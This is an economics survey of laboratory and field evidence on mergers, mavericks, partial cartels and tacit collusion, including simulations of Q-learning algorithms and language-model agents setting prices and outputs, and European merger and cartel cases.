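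*Equilibrium Price Dispersion, Mergers and Synergies* (Davis and Wilson, 2006) extends the results to firms that differ from one another and sell partly different products. Mergers reduced the number of sellers from four to three. Average prices then rose, as the static Nash equilibrium implies, which again suggests a unilateral effect. Savings in marginal cost moderated the increase. But individual markets varied so much that a simulation model used by US competition authorities could not predict them reliably.

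When regulation fixes prices, a merger can harm customers by reducing quality. Han, Kairies-Schwarz and Vomhof had participants run three competing hospitals and choose the quality of treatment. Their choices determined how much money went to real patients. After 15 rounds, two randomly chosen hospitals merged. Average quality was then significantly lower than in markets that kept three hospitals. The average alone does not show whether this happened because the merged hospital had less reason to compete or because the two remaining hospitals had begun to collude.

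### Living through a merger or comparing separate markets

Participants in these experiments mostly played both before and after the merger. In their 2008 capacity experiment, Fonseca and Normann instead used different groups for the markets before and after the merger, and found no significant price rise when two of three equal firms merged. The two approaches can give different results because people who experience a merger bring habits and expectations from the earlier market. Huck and colleagues' explanation depends on that experience, since participants who have only known two firms have no earlier income to defend.

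Comparing separate groups avoids these carry-over effects but makes chance differences between groups matter more. In Davis and Wilson's markets with computerised buyers, all 20 groups faced the same conditions for the first 25 periods, yet their median prices by then ranged from $4.10 to $5.75. The groups whose unit costs would later fall were charging 92 cents less than the other groups with mergers. That chance gap is almost as large as the $1 effect theory predicts for the merger.

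Researchers usually deal with such differences by following the same group over time, but this works less well when the market changes. The correlation between a group's earlier and later prices was 0.90 in the five markets that kept four sellers, but only about 0.33 in the 15 markets with mergers. A group's price before a merger is therefore a weak predictor of its price afterwards, and experiments of both kinds need many groups.

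Davis (2009), in *Pure numbers effects, market power, and tacit collusion in posted offer markets*, compared separate markets over many more periods, without telling participants their rivals' costs or the market demand. When sellers had no market power, groups of three and four stayed competitive, and even pairs often did. Market power raised prices, but the static Nash equilibrium did not correctly predict how prices would differ with the number of sellers. Tacit collusion was weaker in more concentrated markets, which offset part of the rise in the Nash price. Davis attributes the differences in collusion to spare capacity.

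These results support the view that larger groups of sellers collude more only when collusion is measured relative to the Nash price. They do not imply that buyers would pay less after a merger. Davis and Wilson, however, had found a clear price increase in a similar kind of market, so Davis and colleagues tested whether the procedures could explain the difference. Their 144 participants set prices for 160 periods in groups of two and another 160 in groups of three. The experiment varied whether participants knew the market demand and their rivals' costs, and whether they kept the same rivals or met new ones every period.

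In these markets, buyers demanded nine units and sellers could supply twelve. The average Nash price was $3.52 with three sellers and $4.78 with two. Pairs charged significantly more than groups of three when participants had full information and met new rivals each period. When fully informed participants kept the same rivals, as they do in most merger experiments, pairs still charged more, but the difference was not significant. Each of these comparisons involved only six pairs and four groups of three, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. Information by itself had no consistent effect on prices.

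Half the participants moved from groups of three sellers to pairs. Davis and colleagues call this a merger, but no firms actually combined. The experimenters reshuffled everyone into new pairs and nobody shared a firm's profit, so the experiment could not reproduce the pressure that two participants may feel when they have to split one firm's profit. Prices still rose sharply after the number of sellers fell, though part of the increase then tended to disappear.

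Such a decline would be hard to see in a short experiment. Davis and colleagues compared blocks of about 53 periods, whereas Davis and Wilson's markets ended 25 periods after the merger. Prices in the markets without cost savings were still trending upwards over those 25 periods, and only a longer session could have shown whether the increase lasted.

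## Whom do firms merge or collude with when they can choose?

In the merger experiments described so far, the experimenter decided which firms combined. When participants choose their own partners, some profitable mergers never happen, because a firm can often earn more by staying out while its rivals combine and compete less aggressively.

### The insiders' dilemma

Economists call this obstacle the insiders' dilemma. In the earlier three-firm Cournot example, a merger of two firms raises the outsider's profit from 400 to 711. If all three merged, the monopoly would earn 1,600, or 533 for each original firm. A firm that expects its rivals to merge anyway will therefore not sell for less than 711. A firm that bought both rivals at that price would keep only 178, less than the 400 it earns now. So the three firms stay separate, even though a monopoly would raise their combined profit by a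 third.

Lindqvist and Stennek (2005), in *The Insiders' Dilemma*, tested this idea in the laboratory and found support for it. However, participants failed to agree on some mergers that should have happened in equilibrium, because those mergers required an unequal split of the gains. Suppose that two of the firms in the example have already merged and are negotiating with the third. The third firm needs at least 711 to join, which leaves at most 889 for the other two, or about 444 each. That is still better than the 356 each that they earn if the talks fail. But if they insist on splitting the profit equally among all three, at 533 each, the third firm will refuse.

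### Four equal firms and four chances to merge

The dilemma is weaker in a Bertrand market without capacity limits. Firms that compete there earn almost nothing, however many there are, so an outsider gains from its rivals' merger only if prices stay above cost. Darai, Roux and Schneider chose such a market partly for this reason in *Mergers, Mavericks, and Tacit Collusion* (2019). They used the same rules as Fonseca and Normann's 2012 Bertrand experiment, with 300 buyers and a top price of 100, and each group began with four identical firms. Participants at the University of Zurich set prices for 50 periods. After periods 10, 20, 30 and 40, they had two minutes to make and accept merger offers.

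A participant who accepted a merger offer stopped making decisions. The acquirer paid nothing upfront, then set the prices of both firms and split their profits equally with the seller. Merged firms could merge again, with equal shares for all the original owners, until one person controlled all four firms.

Most groups eventually merged into a monopoly. Of the 23 markets, 6 were monopolies in the third block of ten periods, 16 in the fourth and 19 in the last. The other four markets also had at least one merger.

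| Number of firms | Average price | Difference from four firms | Difference after adjusting for the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 | – | – |
| 3 | 11 | −12 | −31 |
| 2 | 44 | +21 | +1 |
| 1 | 99 | +77 | +56 |

Darai and colleagues see strong evidence of coordinated effects in these prices. But most of the increase came when one person gained control of every firm, which left nobody to collude with. The rise as markets went from four firms to two would be better evidence, because the static Nash price is close to zero in both cases. That rise disappears after adjusting for the period, although the adjusted estimate is very imprecise (its standard error is 23 points). Firms could merge but not separate, so markets with fewer firms always came later in the session, and it is hard to distinguish the effect of fewer firms from the effect of time.

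The paper's account of its sessions also seems incomplete. It describes two sessions of 32 people for this version of the experiment, which is enough for 16 markets, not for 23 markets and 19 monopolies.

### Offers to the maverick

A maverick is a firm that keeps undercutting the others and so prevents collusion. Darai and colleagues cite Northwest Airlines, which twice refused to match fare increases by Continental in early 2000. Five other airlines had followed Continental, and all of them withdrew their increases. Merger rules in several jurisdictions give special attention to mavericks. Mavericks are also attractive merger targets in theory, since Kwoka showed in 1989 that a merger in a Cournot market is more likely to be profitable if it absorbs a particularly tough competitor.

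In the Zurich experiment, mavericks attracted more offers. A firm whose prices were 20 points below its rivals' received about 0.4 more offers in the next merger phase. Groups with lower average selling prices also made more offers, about 1.1 more for every 10 points.

Merger offers seem to come from groups that disagree about the price, in which some firms keep asking for much more than the cheapest one charges. Darai and colleagues conclude more broadly that firms try to merge when collusion fails, but their estimates support the narrower claim. The estimated effect of a low selling price assumes that the highest posted price stays the same, and a 10-point increase in that highest price also adds 1.1 offers. If every firm in a group charged 10 points less, the two effects would cancel out and the estimated number of offers would not change.

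More offers did not lead to more mergers. Groups of four that merged at the next opportunity had been charging an average price of 17.5, compared with 36.2 in groups that did not merge, but this difference is not significant (p = 0.167). After adjusting for other features of the market, prices did not predict mergers.

One reason is that firms earning more than their rivals were significantly less likely to accept offers. Firms that undercut were as likely to accept as other firms with similar profits, so being a maverick did not in itself make a firm reluctant.

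A successful maverick can have good reason to refuse. A quarter of the monopoly profit is 7,500 per period, and a firm that serves all 300 buyers earns more than that at any price above 25. At a price of 30, it earns 9,000 while its rivals earn nothing.

A merger among the other three firms would not make it easier to keep the maverick from undercutting. If the merged firm charged 100 for all three of its firms and the maverick matched that price, the buyers would divide equally between the four firms. The maverick would still earn 7,500 by colluding and almost 30,000 by undercutting, so its minimum discount factor would remain 0.75. If the four firms merged in pairs instead, each pair would get half the buyers and the minimum would fall to 0.50. The three-firm merger could also lower the maverick's minimum to 0.50 by pricing two of its firms out of the market, but it would give up a third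 of its collusive sales.

Darai and colleagues checked this reasoning by estimating what each firm could expect to earn by accepting or refusing, assuming that posted prices stayed the same. Firms were more likely to accept the higher their expected earnings from accepting and the lower their expected earnings from refusing, although both results are significant only at the 10 per cent level.

The Truth on the Market blog post *Inevitable Monopolies and More Maverick Madness* (2020) objects that people who set low prices may have misunderstood the game, and that most mavericks merged in the end. The second point is right, since 19 of the 23 markets became monopolies. Refusals mostly delayed mergers. Misunderstanding is also plausible, because at the average four-firm price of 23, even a firm that won every sale would have earned only 6,900, less than its share of a monopoly. Refusing to merge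 made financial sense only in groups with higher prices, or for someone who expected a better opportunity later.

### Merging when collusion already works

Seven other groups could chat before every period. They charged 99 on average when they had four firms and almost 100 when they had three or two, so a merger could hardly raise their prices. Five of the seven still merged into monopolies.

Participants knew when the experiment would end, and the most common argument for merging in their messages was that someone might undercut the others in the last few periods. A merger removed that risk. The other two groups never merged and kept prices close to the monopoly level throughout.

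Darai and colleagues had expected chat to reduce the need for mergers. They also expected fewer mergers in a version that banned monopolies, but six of its seven groups merged until only two firms were left. Merging cost nothing in any of these versions, and no authority could block a merger except the final one, to monopoly, in the version with the ban. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whom firms approach than of how often real firms would merge.

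### Paying an aggressive rival to leave

All the firms that joined these mergers shared the gains. If one firm has to pay for a maverick's exit, its other rivals benefit without paying.

In *Maverick*, Engel and Ockenfels studied people who compete aggressively because they like to be ahead. Before the main experiment, participants in Bonn made 32 choices about dividing money between themselves and a stranger. Some were "rivalistic", meaning they gave up money to increase their lead over the stranger. Others cared only about their own earnings, but most participants gave up some money to help the stranger.

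In the main experiment, two participants played a Cournot market for ten rounds while a third watched, and then all three played for ten more. The price was 100 minus total output, and firms had no production costs. The entrant was rivalistic in 9 groups, selfish in 11 and generous in 11.

On average, the type of entrant did not affect output. It mattered only when the two established firms had been colluding. If they had each produced 25 units, the joint-profit maximum, the estimates imply that each firm later produced about 3.8 units more with a rivalistic entrant than with a generous one. A selfish entrant had the same effect, which suggests that generous people tend to go along with existing collusion and others do not. This is a weaker claim than saying that a desire to win disrupts collusion.

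Rivalistic entrants did differ from the others in one way. After they entered, the established firms produced less than their earlier behaviour implied, as if making room for an aggressive rival. The reduction was about 2.4 units per firm over the first nine rounds (p = 0.002), but was not significant when the tenth round was included.

The original experiment had a third part, in which the established firms could pay the entrant to leave for another ten rounds. Each established firm named the most it would pay, and the entrant named the least it would accept. The computer picked one of the two offers at random, and if that offer met the entrant's minimum, the firm that made it paid the minimum alone. The working-paper version, *Maverick* (2013), reports that aggressive entrants did not create enough incentive for a buyout.

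The equilibrium profits show why. The table compares a selfish entrant with a mildly rivalistic one, who values each unit of their lead over a rival as much as half a unit of profit.

| Entrant | Entrant's profit | Each established firm's profit | Each established firm's gain if the entrant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 625 | 625 | 486 |
| Rivalistic | 741 | 494 | 617 |

The two established firms would together gain much more from the entrant's exit than the entrant would lose, but neither would gain enough to pay for it alone. A rivalistic entrant does more damage, which makes its exit more valuable, but it also earns more by staying. It would want more than 741 to leave, because it would also lose the pleasure of being ahead. A buyout by one firm would therefore make sense only if the two remaining firms expected to collude afterwards, and even then only barely, since full collusion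 would raise the payer's gain from 617 to 756.

Temporary aggression may be less of a threat to collusion. Engel and Ockenfels describe an auction experiment by Li and Plott (2009) in which eight bidders had learned to collude perfectly. The experimenters secretly gave some of them a reason to bid more aggressively for two periods. Other bidders retaliated and a price war followed, but the group eventually returned to collusion.

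### Cartels that leave some firms out

Firms that cannot merge with a rival can also collude without that rival. Most theories of collusion assume that every firm takes part, but many real cartels have left some firms out. Bos and Harrington (2010) explain which firms join when capacities are unequal. In their model, a cartel is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. When firms are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which the largest firms join and the smaller ones stay out. The outsiders charge slightly less than the cartel and sell everything they can produce, while the members hold back output to keep the price high.

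Gomez-Martinez adapted this model for his merger experiment. Six firms had capacities of 80, 70, 60, 20, 20 and 20 units, a total of 270. There were only 120 buyers, each willing to pay up to 10, and firms chose whole-number prices. Firms outside a cartel could serve every buyer if their combined capacity was at least 120 units, so a cartel needed a capacity of more than 150 to have any customers. The table shows profits per period if all six firms collude at a price of 10, and if only the three large ones do.

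| Capacity | All six collude | Three large firms collude |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 356 | 229 |
| 70 | 311 | 200 |
| 60 | 267 | 171 |
| 20 (each of three) | 89 | 180 |

A small firm earns twice as much outside the cartel as inside it. A large firm cannot do the same. The three members stay in the cartel because it would break down if any of them left. If the firm with 60 units left, the outsiders would have 120 units and could serve the whole market. The price would then fall to 1, and the firm that left would earn only about 27.

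The simulated merger combined the firm with 70 units of capacity and one with 20, leaving capacities of 90, 80, 60, 20 and 20. It brought one of the small outsiders into the cartel, so the cartel no longer needed all three large firms. If the firm with 60 units left, the outsiders would have only 100 units and the two remaining members would still have 20 customers. If those two kept charging 10, the firm that left could charge 9 and earn 540, compared with 209 if it stayed.

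The three-firm cartel is therefore no longer stable in theory. The cartels that are stable after the merger require a discount factor of at least 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the three large firms before it, so prices should fall. A theory that assumes every firm colludes implies no change in prices, because the minimum discount factor for a cartel of all the firms is 0.56 both before and after the merger. The merger should have no unilateral effect either, since the static Nash price is 1 in both markets.

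The experiment involved 176 students in Amsterdam and had 32 markets of each kind. Each market lasted 15 rounds. Every five rounds, each firm decided whether to pay a small fee to join a chat with the other firms that chose to join.

Partial cartels were common. In half the markets, there was at least one round in which two or more firms charged 10 and still made sales while others undercut them. The firms in a market never all charged 10 at once, and they all joined the chat in only 11 of 192 cases. Before the merger, large firms joined the chat more often than small ones, and most cartels contained only large firms. After the merger, most cartels included both.

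Prices fell by about 20 per cent overall after the merger, but the fall was not significant (p = 0.11). It was concentrated in markets where the firms that talked controlled at least 60 per cent of capacity, enough for a cartel to have customers. Prices in those markets were more than 30 per cent lower after the merger (p = 0.025), while the merger made no significant difference in the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the overall one because participants chose whether to talk, so these markets were not a random sample. Cartels also kept to their agreements for fewer rounds after the merger, 4.8 of 15 compared with 8.9 before (p = 0.015).

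Contrary to the stability condition, all three large firms colluded in a considerable number of markets after the merger, even though one of them could have gained by leaving. Gomez-Martinez suggests that people care more about whether members are tempted to cheat and whether profits are fairly even. The three-firm cartel does well by both standards. Its minimum discount factor falls from 0.71 to 0.65 after the merger, and its members earn between 209 and 313 each, compared with 180 for a small outsider. No cartel contained only the two largest firms, which would have earned about 100 each while the third earned 540.

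The firm whose restraint would most help the others often has the least reason to join them, but this depends on what it expects to happen if it stays out. A maverick that wins every sale and a Cournot outsider whose rivals have merged both earn more by remaining independent. The large firms in Amsterdam were as important to their cartel, but before the merger they had good reason to join because the cartel could not survive if one of them left. A firm has a reason to stay out if the others would continue to hold back without it.

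## Do learning algorithms handle inequality better than people?

In simulations by Martin and colleagues, pairs of simple learning algorithms restricted output in Cournot markets with unequal costs. People generally do so in such markets only if they can talk to each other. Martin and colleagues concluded that unequal markets may even be more collusive than equal ones when algorithms make the decisions. That conclusion depends on measuring collusion by output rather than profit, because the most unequal pairs gained no profit.

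### How the algorithms learn

The algorithms use Q-learning, a form of trial and error that needs no knowledge of costs or demand. Each algorithm keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every possible choice in every possible situation. Here a situation is the pair of outputs from the previous period. Each firm can make 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 45 units, so there are 256 situations and 4,096 estimates. After each period, the algorithm revises the estimate for the choice it has just made:

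new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate for the new situation)

The last term, in which 0.95 is the discount factor, lets the algorithm learn that a large output can be profitable now but lead its rival to produce a lot too. The algorithm usually chooses the output with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to test whether it does better. Random choices become rarer over time. With the settings Martin and colleagues used, the algorithm still chooses at random 71 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 3 per cent of the time after a million.

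The simulations covered seven markets with two firms each, in which the price is 91 minus total output. Both firms had a unit cost of 19 in the first market. From each market to the next, one firm's cost fell by three and the other's rose by three, reaching 1 and 37 in the seventh. Total output in the static Nash equilibrium is 48 in all seven. Each market had 1,000 simulations, and each simulation ran until neither algorithm's preferred choice in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods.

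### Measuring collusion by output and by profit

In every market, total output was about 40 and buyers paid about 51, compared with the Nash price of 43. Output rose slightly as the difference between the firms' costs grew. The table shows the index of collusion calculated first from output and then from profit.

| | Costs of 19 and 19 | Costs of 1 and 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash output | 48 | 48 |
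| Joint-profit-maximising output | 36 | 45 |
| Observed output | About 40 | About 40 |
| Index based on output | 67% | 267% |
| Nash profit | 1,152 | 1,800 |
| Maximum joint profit | 1,296 | 2,025 |
| Observed profit | About 1,275 | About 1,800 |
| Index based on profit | 85% | 0% |

The output index rises with inequality because its benchmark, the cut in output that full collusion requires, shrinks from 12 units in the equal market to 3 in the most unequal one. The required cut shrinks because the low-cost firm, which makes everything at the joint-profit maximum, produces more as its cost falls. An index above 100 per cent means that the algorithms cut output by more than the amount that would maximise their combined profit.

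They also divided production inefficiently. With a total output of 40, the most unequal pair could earn 1,800 only if the high-cost firm made between 5 and 6 units. That is close to its Nash output of 6, so the low-cost firm must have made nearly all the cuts in output. Each unit the high-cost firm made cost 36 more than it would have cost its rival. This added about 200 to the pair's costs, which accounts for most of the 225 by which its earnings fell short of the maximum.

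The maximum joint profit may be too demanding a standard, because reaching it requires closing the high-cost firm, which is unrealistic without side payments. A less demanding standard is about 1,909, which the pair could have earned with both firms producing and neither earning less than its Nash profit. The algorithms gained nothing by this standard either.

In a second set of simulations, Martin and colleagues kept the low-cost firm's cost at 19 and raised only its rival's, so the output that maximised joint profit stayed at 36 units. The algorithms again produced much less than the Nash output. However, the published measures of fit imply that the six unequal pairs earned on average at most 41 per cent of the possible increase in profit, compared with 85 per cent for the equal pair.

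Inequality between firms therefore did not protect buyers from these algorithms, although it seems to protect them when people set output without talking. But it did not make the algorithms better at colluding in the sense that matters to firms.

### How they divided the profit

Martin and colleagues found that equal relative gains, which raises both firms' profits by the same percentage, described the results best. The version that fits total profit best measures gains from what each firm could earn in an all-out price war, with its rival producing the maximum of 45 units, rather than from the Nash profits.

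The choice of starting point matters. With costs of 13 and 25, the price-war version gives the low-cost firm about 965 and the high-cost firm 391, or 7 and 21 per cent more than their Nash profits. These profits are almost identical to the 958 and 396 given by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution based on Nash profits, and the two solutions fit total profit about equally well. We therefore cannot tell from the simulations which rule, if either, the algorithms were following.

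Total profits followed the price-war version closely, about 2 per cent below it. This implies that the algorithms together earned about 1,335 in the market with costs of 13 and 25, or 37 per cent of the possible gain.

When costs are 1 and 37, the low-cost firm earns about 1,751 in the price-war version, slightly less than its Nash profit of 1,764. Martin and colleagues write that both firms earned significantly more than in the Nash equilibrium at every level of inequality. That cannot be true of this market if the firms' combined profit was only the Nash total.

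### Retaliation or incomplete learning

High profits can also arise because algorithms have not learned how to exploit each other. Martin and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the algorithms' memory of the previous period, which made retaliation impossible. Output and profits then returned almost to the Nash level in all seven markets. They also checked whether a firm with memory could gain by cheating once. Neither firm could in more than 60 per cent of simulations, and only the low-cost firm could in about 15 per cent.

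Removing memory does not always restore competition. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), Q-learners without memory still priced above the competitive level if they rarely experimented and usually changed their prices at the same time. Without memory they could not have been retaliating, so high prices alone do not show that algorithms have learned to punish cheating. In the Cournot simulations, play returned to Nash when memory was removed, which is good evidence that memory mattered there.

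### Unequal costs when algorithms set prices

An earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), found a smaller effect of inequality on profit. Pairs of Q-learners set prices for similar but not identical products. When the researchers forced one of two equal firms to cut its price, the other cut its price in the next period, and both then gradually returned to the old level. The firm forced to cut first lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit on average.

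They then kept one firm's unit cost at 1 and lowered the other's.

| Low-cost firm's unit cost | Its share of sales in the Nash equilibrium | Index based on profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 85% |
| 0.75 | 59% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 72% | 71% |

The high-cost firm gained proportionally more. In the most unequal market, its ratio of profit to Nash profit was 44 per cent higher than its rival's. Calvano and colleagues argue that this division explains the fall in the index, because maximising joint profit would require the low-cost firm to expand and the high-cost firm to shrink. In their view, inequality led the algorithms to an arrangement that earned less in total, but did not make it harder for them to coordinate. The same explanation fits the Cournot results. The loss is probably smaller in Calvano and colleagues' market because the products differ, so maximising joint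 profit does not require the high-cost firm to close.

### Language models with unequal abilities

Firms can also delegate pricing to language models, which settle much faster than Q-learners. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) made pairs of models unequal in several ways while keeping their costs the same. They used versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model, and ran each pairing ten times for up to 1,000 periods. The Nash price was about 1.47 and the joint-profit-maximising price about 1.92.

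| Pair | Average price | Index of collusion | Periods to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | 1.80 | 74% | 195 |
| One patient, one told to maximise immediate profit | 1.62 | 33% | 141 |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 24% | 151 |
| One large (32 billion parameters), one small (14 billion) | 1.78 | 68% | 458 |
| One model, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 25% | Never settled |

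Differences in patience and information greatly reduced prices, as theory predicts. A difference in size hardly affected the price but more than doubled the time needed to settle. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as a leader that anchored the price for the smaller one. In the run they examine, however, the larger model charged less than its rival on average, both before the two settled (1.82 compared with 1.89) and after (1.75 compared with 1.80). It behaved more like a firm that benefits from a rival's higher price than like the price leaders in earlier experiments.

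They also conclude that pairing a language model with a Q-learner prevents collusion entirely. The pairing did prevent stable prices, but the average price was as high as in the pairs with unequal information, even though that average counts only the lower of the two final prices.

Five further runs of each pairing with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini are harder to interpret. Two patient copies charged 2.31, well above the price that would maximise their combined profit. Unequal patience lowered the price to 2.00, and unequal information lowered it to 2.09. Keppo and colleagues count the lower prices as weaker collusion, but both are closer to the price that maximises combined profit.

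In Lee's four-firm markets, mixed groups of models earned on average 31 per cent of the possible gain from collusion, and groups with four copies of one model earned 40 per cent. The difference was not significant. The effect of mixing depended on which models were in the market, and markets with one model from each company earned only 2 per cent. Prices were especially unlikely to settle when OpenAI's GPT-5 nano was included. They settled in 11 of the 100 runs with it and in 102 of the 120 without it.

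Cost differences can even help language models collude if each firm is the cheaper producer of a different good. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had pairs of identical models choose how much of two goods to produce in each of 50 rounds. One firm could make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and its rival's costs were the reverse. The models could not communicate, but many pairs divided the markets, each firm specialising in the good it made more cheaply. With the paper's demand figures, complete specialisation raises each firm's profit from about 1,444 in the Nash equilibrium to 1,800.

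A pair with costs of 49 and 50 also divided the markets. This difference hardly changes profits, but it indicates which firm should take which good. In a market with only one good, a slight cost difference had the opposite effect on people. Lin and colleagues' experiment does not show what language models would do if one firm had lower costs for every good, because its firms were equal overall.

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) comes closer to a market with large and small firms. Five firms run by the same model, GPT-4, ended up with different market shares, and the leading firms made most of the output cuts. Every firm earned at least its Nash profit, though some gained more than others. The evidence comes from only three runs.

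### Why algorithms can settle on unequal shares

One advantage Q-learners have is that they get far more practice than people. The Cournot algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of periods to find an arrangement. After 35 periods, the minimum length of Mason and colleagues' sessions with people, they would still have been choosing almost entirely at random. Equal pairs of people also became more collusive over 1,200 periods, so unequal pairs of people might do better with much more time.

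The algorithms mostly learn how to deal with one particular rival and do not learn a general rule for sharing a market. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained algorithms new partners, the index fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its earlier level. Long practice cannot explain the results of language models, which settle in far fewer periods, perhaps because their training data include discussions of price wars and cooperation.

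Q-learners also learn only from their own profit, so fairness does not influence their choices. An equal split of profits fitted the Cournot simulations worst of all the bargaining solutions. Yet high-cost firms gained proportionally more, much as they do when people can talk, possibly because low-cost firms have more to lose from a price war. With costs of 1 and 37, a rival that produced 45 units would reduce the low-cost firm's profit to 71 per cent below its Nash level, and the high-cost firm's to 44 per cent below. A high-cost firm's larger proportional gain therefore does not by itself show that people were trying to be fair.

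Finally, both Q-learners in a pair used the same learning rule, discount factor and schedule for experimenting, while two people rarely match so closely. Language models paired with Q-learners failed to settle, which suggests that this similarity helps. Some differences seem harmless, though. Siegieda (2026) reports that in earlier work with Zawisza, giving two Q-learners unequal memories made collusion more stable.

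Real firms would also choose their own algorithms, and a low-cost firm may not want one that cooperates. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) treats this choice as part of the game. When the two firms had unit costs of 1 and 0.8, collusion no longer persisted, because the low-cost firm gained by choosing an algorithm that deviated.

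## Do real mergers and cartels show the same pattern?

The field evidence differs for tacit collusion and cartels. European officials rarely expected a merger to lead to tacit collusion unless it left two leading firms of similar size. But the cartels they prosecuted had about six members on average, often of very different sizes.

### What officials expected from mergers

Tacit collusion is generally legal, so there are no court cases to show how often it occurs. *Tacit collusion, firm asymmetries and numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2011) examines mergers in which the European Commission had to predict whether tacit collusion would follow. *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies and Olczak, 2008) describes an earlier version of the analysis and compares it with evidence on cartels.

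The researchers searched more than 2,400 merger decisions from 1990 to 2004 and found 62 in which the Commission had seriously considered coordinated effects, which it then called "collective dominance". It intervened in 25 of these mergers, which covered 222 markets. It expected collective dominance in 29 markets, dominance by a single firm in 89, and no problem in the other 104.

Tacit collusion also depends on conditions that are hard to measure, such as barriers to entry and how easily firms can see each other's prices. Most of the mergers involved closely related products or the same product in several countries, so the researchers assumed that these conditions were the same in every market a given merger affected. On that assumption, if the Commission objected in one market and not in another, the difference must have come from the firms' market shares.

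A statistical model that used only the combined share of the two largest firms and the ratio between their shares classified 79 per cent of the decisions correctly. Always guessing "no problem" would have been right 47 per cent of the time. The table shows the model's predictions for different shares after a merger.

| Largest firm's share | Single dominance | No intervention | Collective dominance |
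|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Second firm below 18% | Second firm 18–35% | Second firm above 35% |
| 55% | Second firm below 37% | Never | Second firm above 37% |
| 65% | Always | Never | Never |

With a leader at 45 per cent, a medium-sized rival was apparently big enough to restrain it but too small to collude with it.

These decisions record what officials believed would happen, and the Commission blocked or altered the mergers that worried it most. Davies and Olczak point out that experiments also find tacit collusion mainly between two equal firms. But officials and experimenters had learned the same theory, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Officials also became more cautious about citing coordinated effects. In 13 comparable mergers between May 2004 and mid-2007, covering 274 markets, the Commission cited possible coordinated effects in only two markets, both times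 alongside unilateral effects.

### Who joins a cartel

Davies and Olczak also collected market shares for 41 cartels that the Commission successfully prosecuted between 1990 and 2006. The median cartel had five members and the mean was six. They applied the merger model to these cartels and found that only five had the structure that officials associated with tacit collusion. Eleven looked like markets with one dominant firm, and the other 25 would have raised neither concern.

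In some of the unequal cartels, the largest member made about half of the cartel's sales and the next largest made a fifth or less. In many others, no member made much more than 40 per cent of the cartel's sales, and several smaller firms took part. Some of the largest members had a smaller share of their market than of their cartel's sales, because the median cartel covered about 90 per cent of its market and seven covered less than 70 per cent.

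The most likely explanation for the contrast is that cartel members talk to each other. Davies and Olczak suggest that communication greatly extends the range of markets in which firms can collude. Laboratory experiments support this, since chat raised prices among pairs of unequal firms and in groups of up to eight. Talking also lets firms arrange compensation. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, whose members had very different market shares, a firm that sold more than its quota was expected to buy from one that had sold less, which worked as a side payment.

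However, the sample contains only cartels that the authorities caught. A cartel with more members has more people who might confess, and a cartel of unequal firms may have more members with a grievance, so both kinds may be overrepresented. Pairs of equal firms may also be missing from the records because they can collude without talking and so don't need to break the law. Economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow add that a cartel's high prices may keep more firms in business, in which case the large number of firms would be partly a result of the cartel.

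There is also no count of the markets in which firms could have formed a cartel but did not. If most industries have several unequal firms, most cartels will too, even if equal pairs are more likely to form one. The five cartels with two similar leading firms make up 12 per cent of the cartel sample. In the merger sample, officials expected collective dominance in 13 per cent of markets. The merger sample is not a cross-section of the economy either, but the comparison shows why the cartel figures, which establish that very unequal firms can form a cartel, cannot rule out that inequality hinders collusion.

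### Quotas for small oil producers

Oil producers have set output quotas openly under government authority, so their bargaining is easier to observe than a secret cartel's. Some smaller producers exceeded their quotas and later obtained better terms.

The East Texas oilfield, discovered in 1930, had hundreds of small operators alongside a few large companies. By the summer of 1931, the price of a barrel had fallen from about a dollar to less than 20 cents, and many producers were ignoring the state's production limits. In August the governor sent in the National Guard to shut the wells. The field reopened in September with a limit of about 400,000 barrels a day and an equal allowance of 225 barrels for each well.

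The equal allowance favoured small operators, who typically had more wells per acre. It also let producers raise their quotas by drilling more wells. A separate Texas law prevented deep cuts to wells with very low output. Even so, producers kept selling illegal "hot oil" above their quotas, and in 1935 Congress banned its shipment between states.

The operators overproduced partly because they shared an underground reservoir, and oil that one left in the ground could flow to a neighbour's well. A small firm in an ordinary market does not lose its raw material to a rival by waiting, so it has less reason to overproduce than these operators had.

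OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, introduced quotas for its members in 1982 and revised them in 1983. The total stayed at 17.5 million barrels a day, so any increase for one member had to come from another.

| Member | 1982 quota (million barrels a day) | 1983 quota | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 7.15 | 5.00 | −30% |
| Iran | 1.20 | 2.40 | +100% |
| Libya | 0.75 | 1.10 | +47% |
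| Kuwait | 0.80 | 1.05 | +31% |
| Venezuela | 1.50 | 1.68 | +12% |
| Eight other members | 6.10 | 6.28 | +3% |

Iran had produced more than 2 million barrels a day in 1982 and Libya about 1.1 million, both far above their quotas. The new quotas largely allowed this output. Saudi Arabia's figure for 1983 was the amount left over after the other members' quotas, because it had agreed to adjust its output to support the price.

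This resembles the laboratory finding that the weaker firm gains more when unequal firms can talk. But the three smallest members, Gabon, Ecuador and Qatar, received no increase, so small size alone did not win a larger quota. Iran had been a much larger producer before its 1979 revolution and needed revenue for its war with Iraq, so it had the capacity and a reason to exceed the limit.

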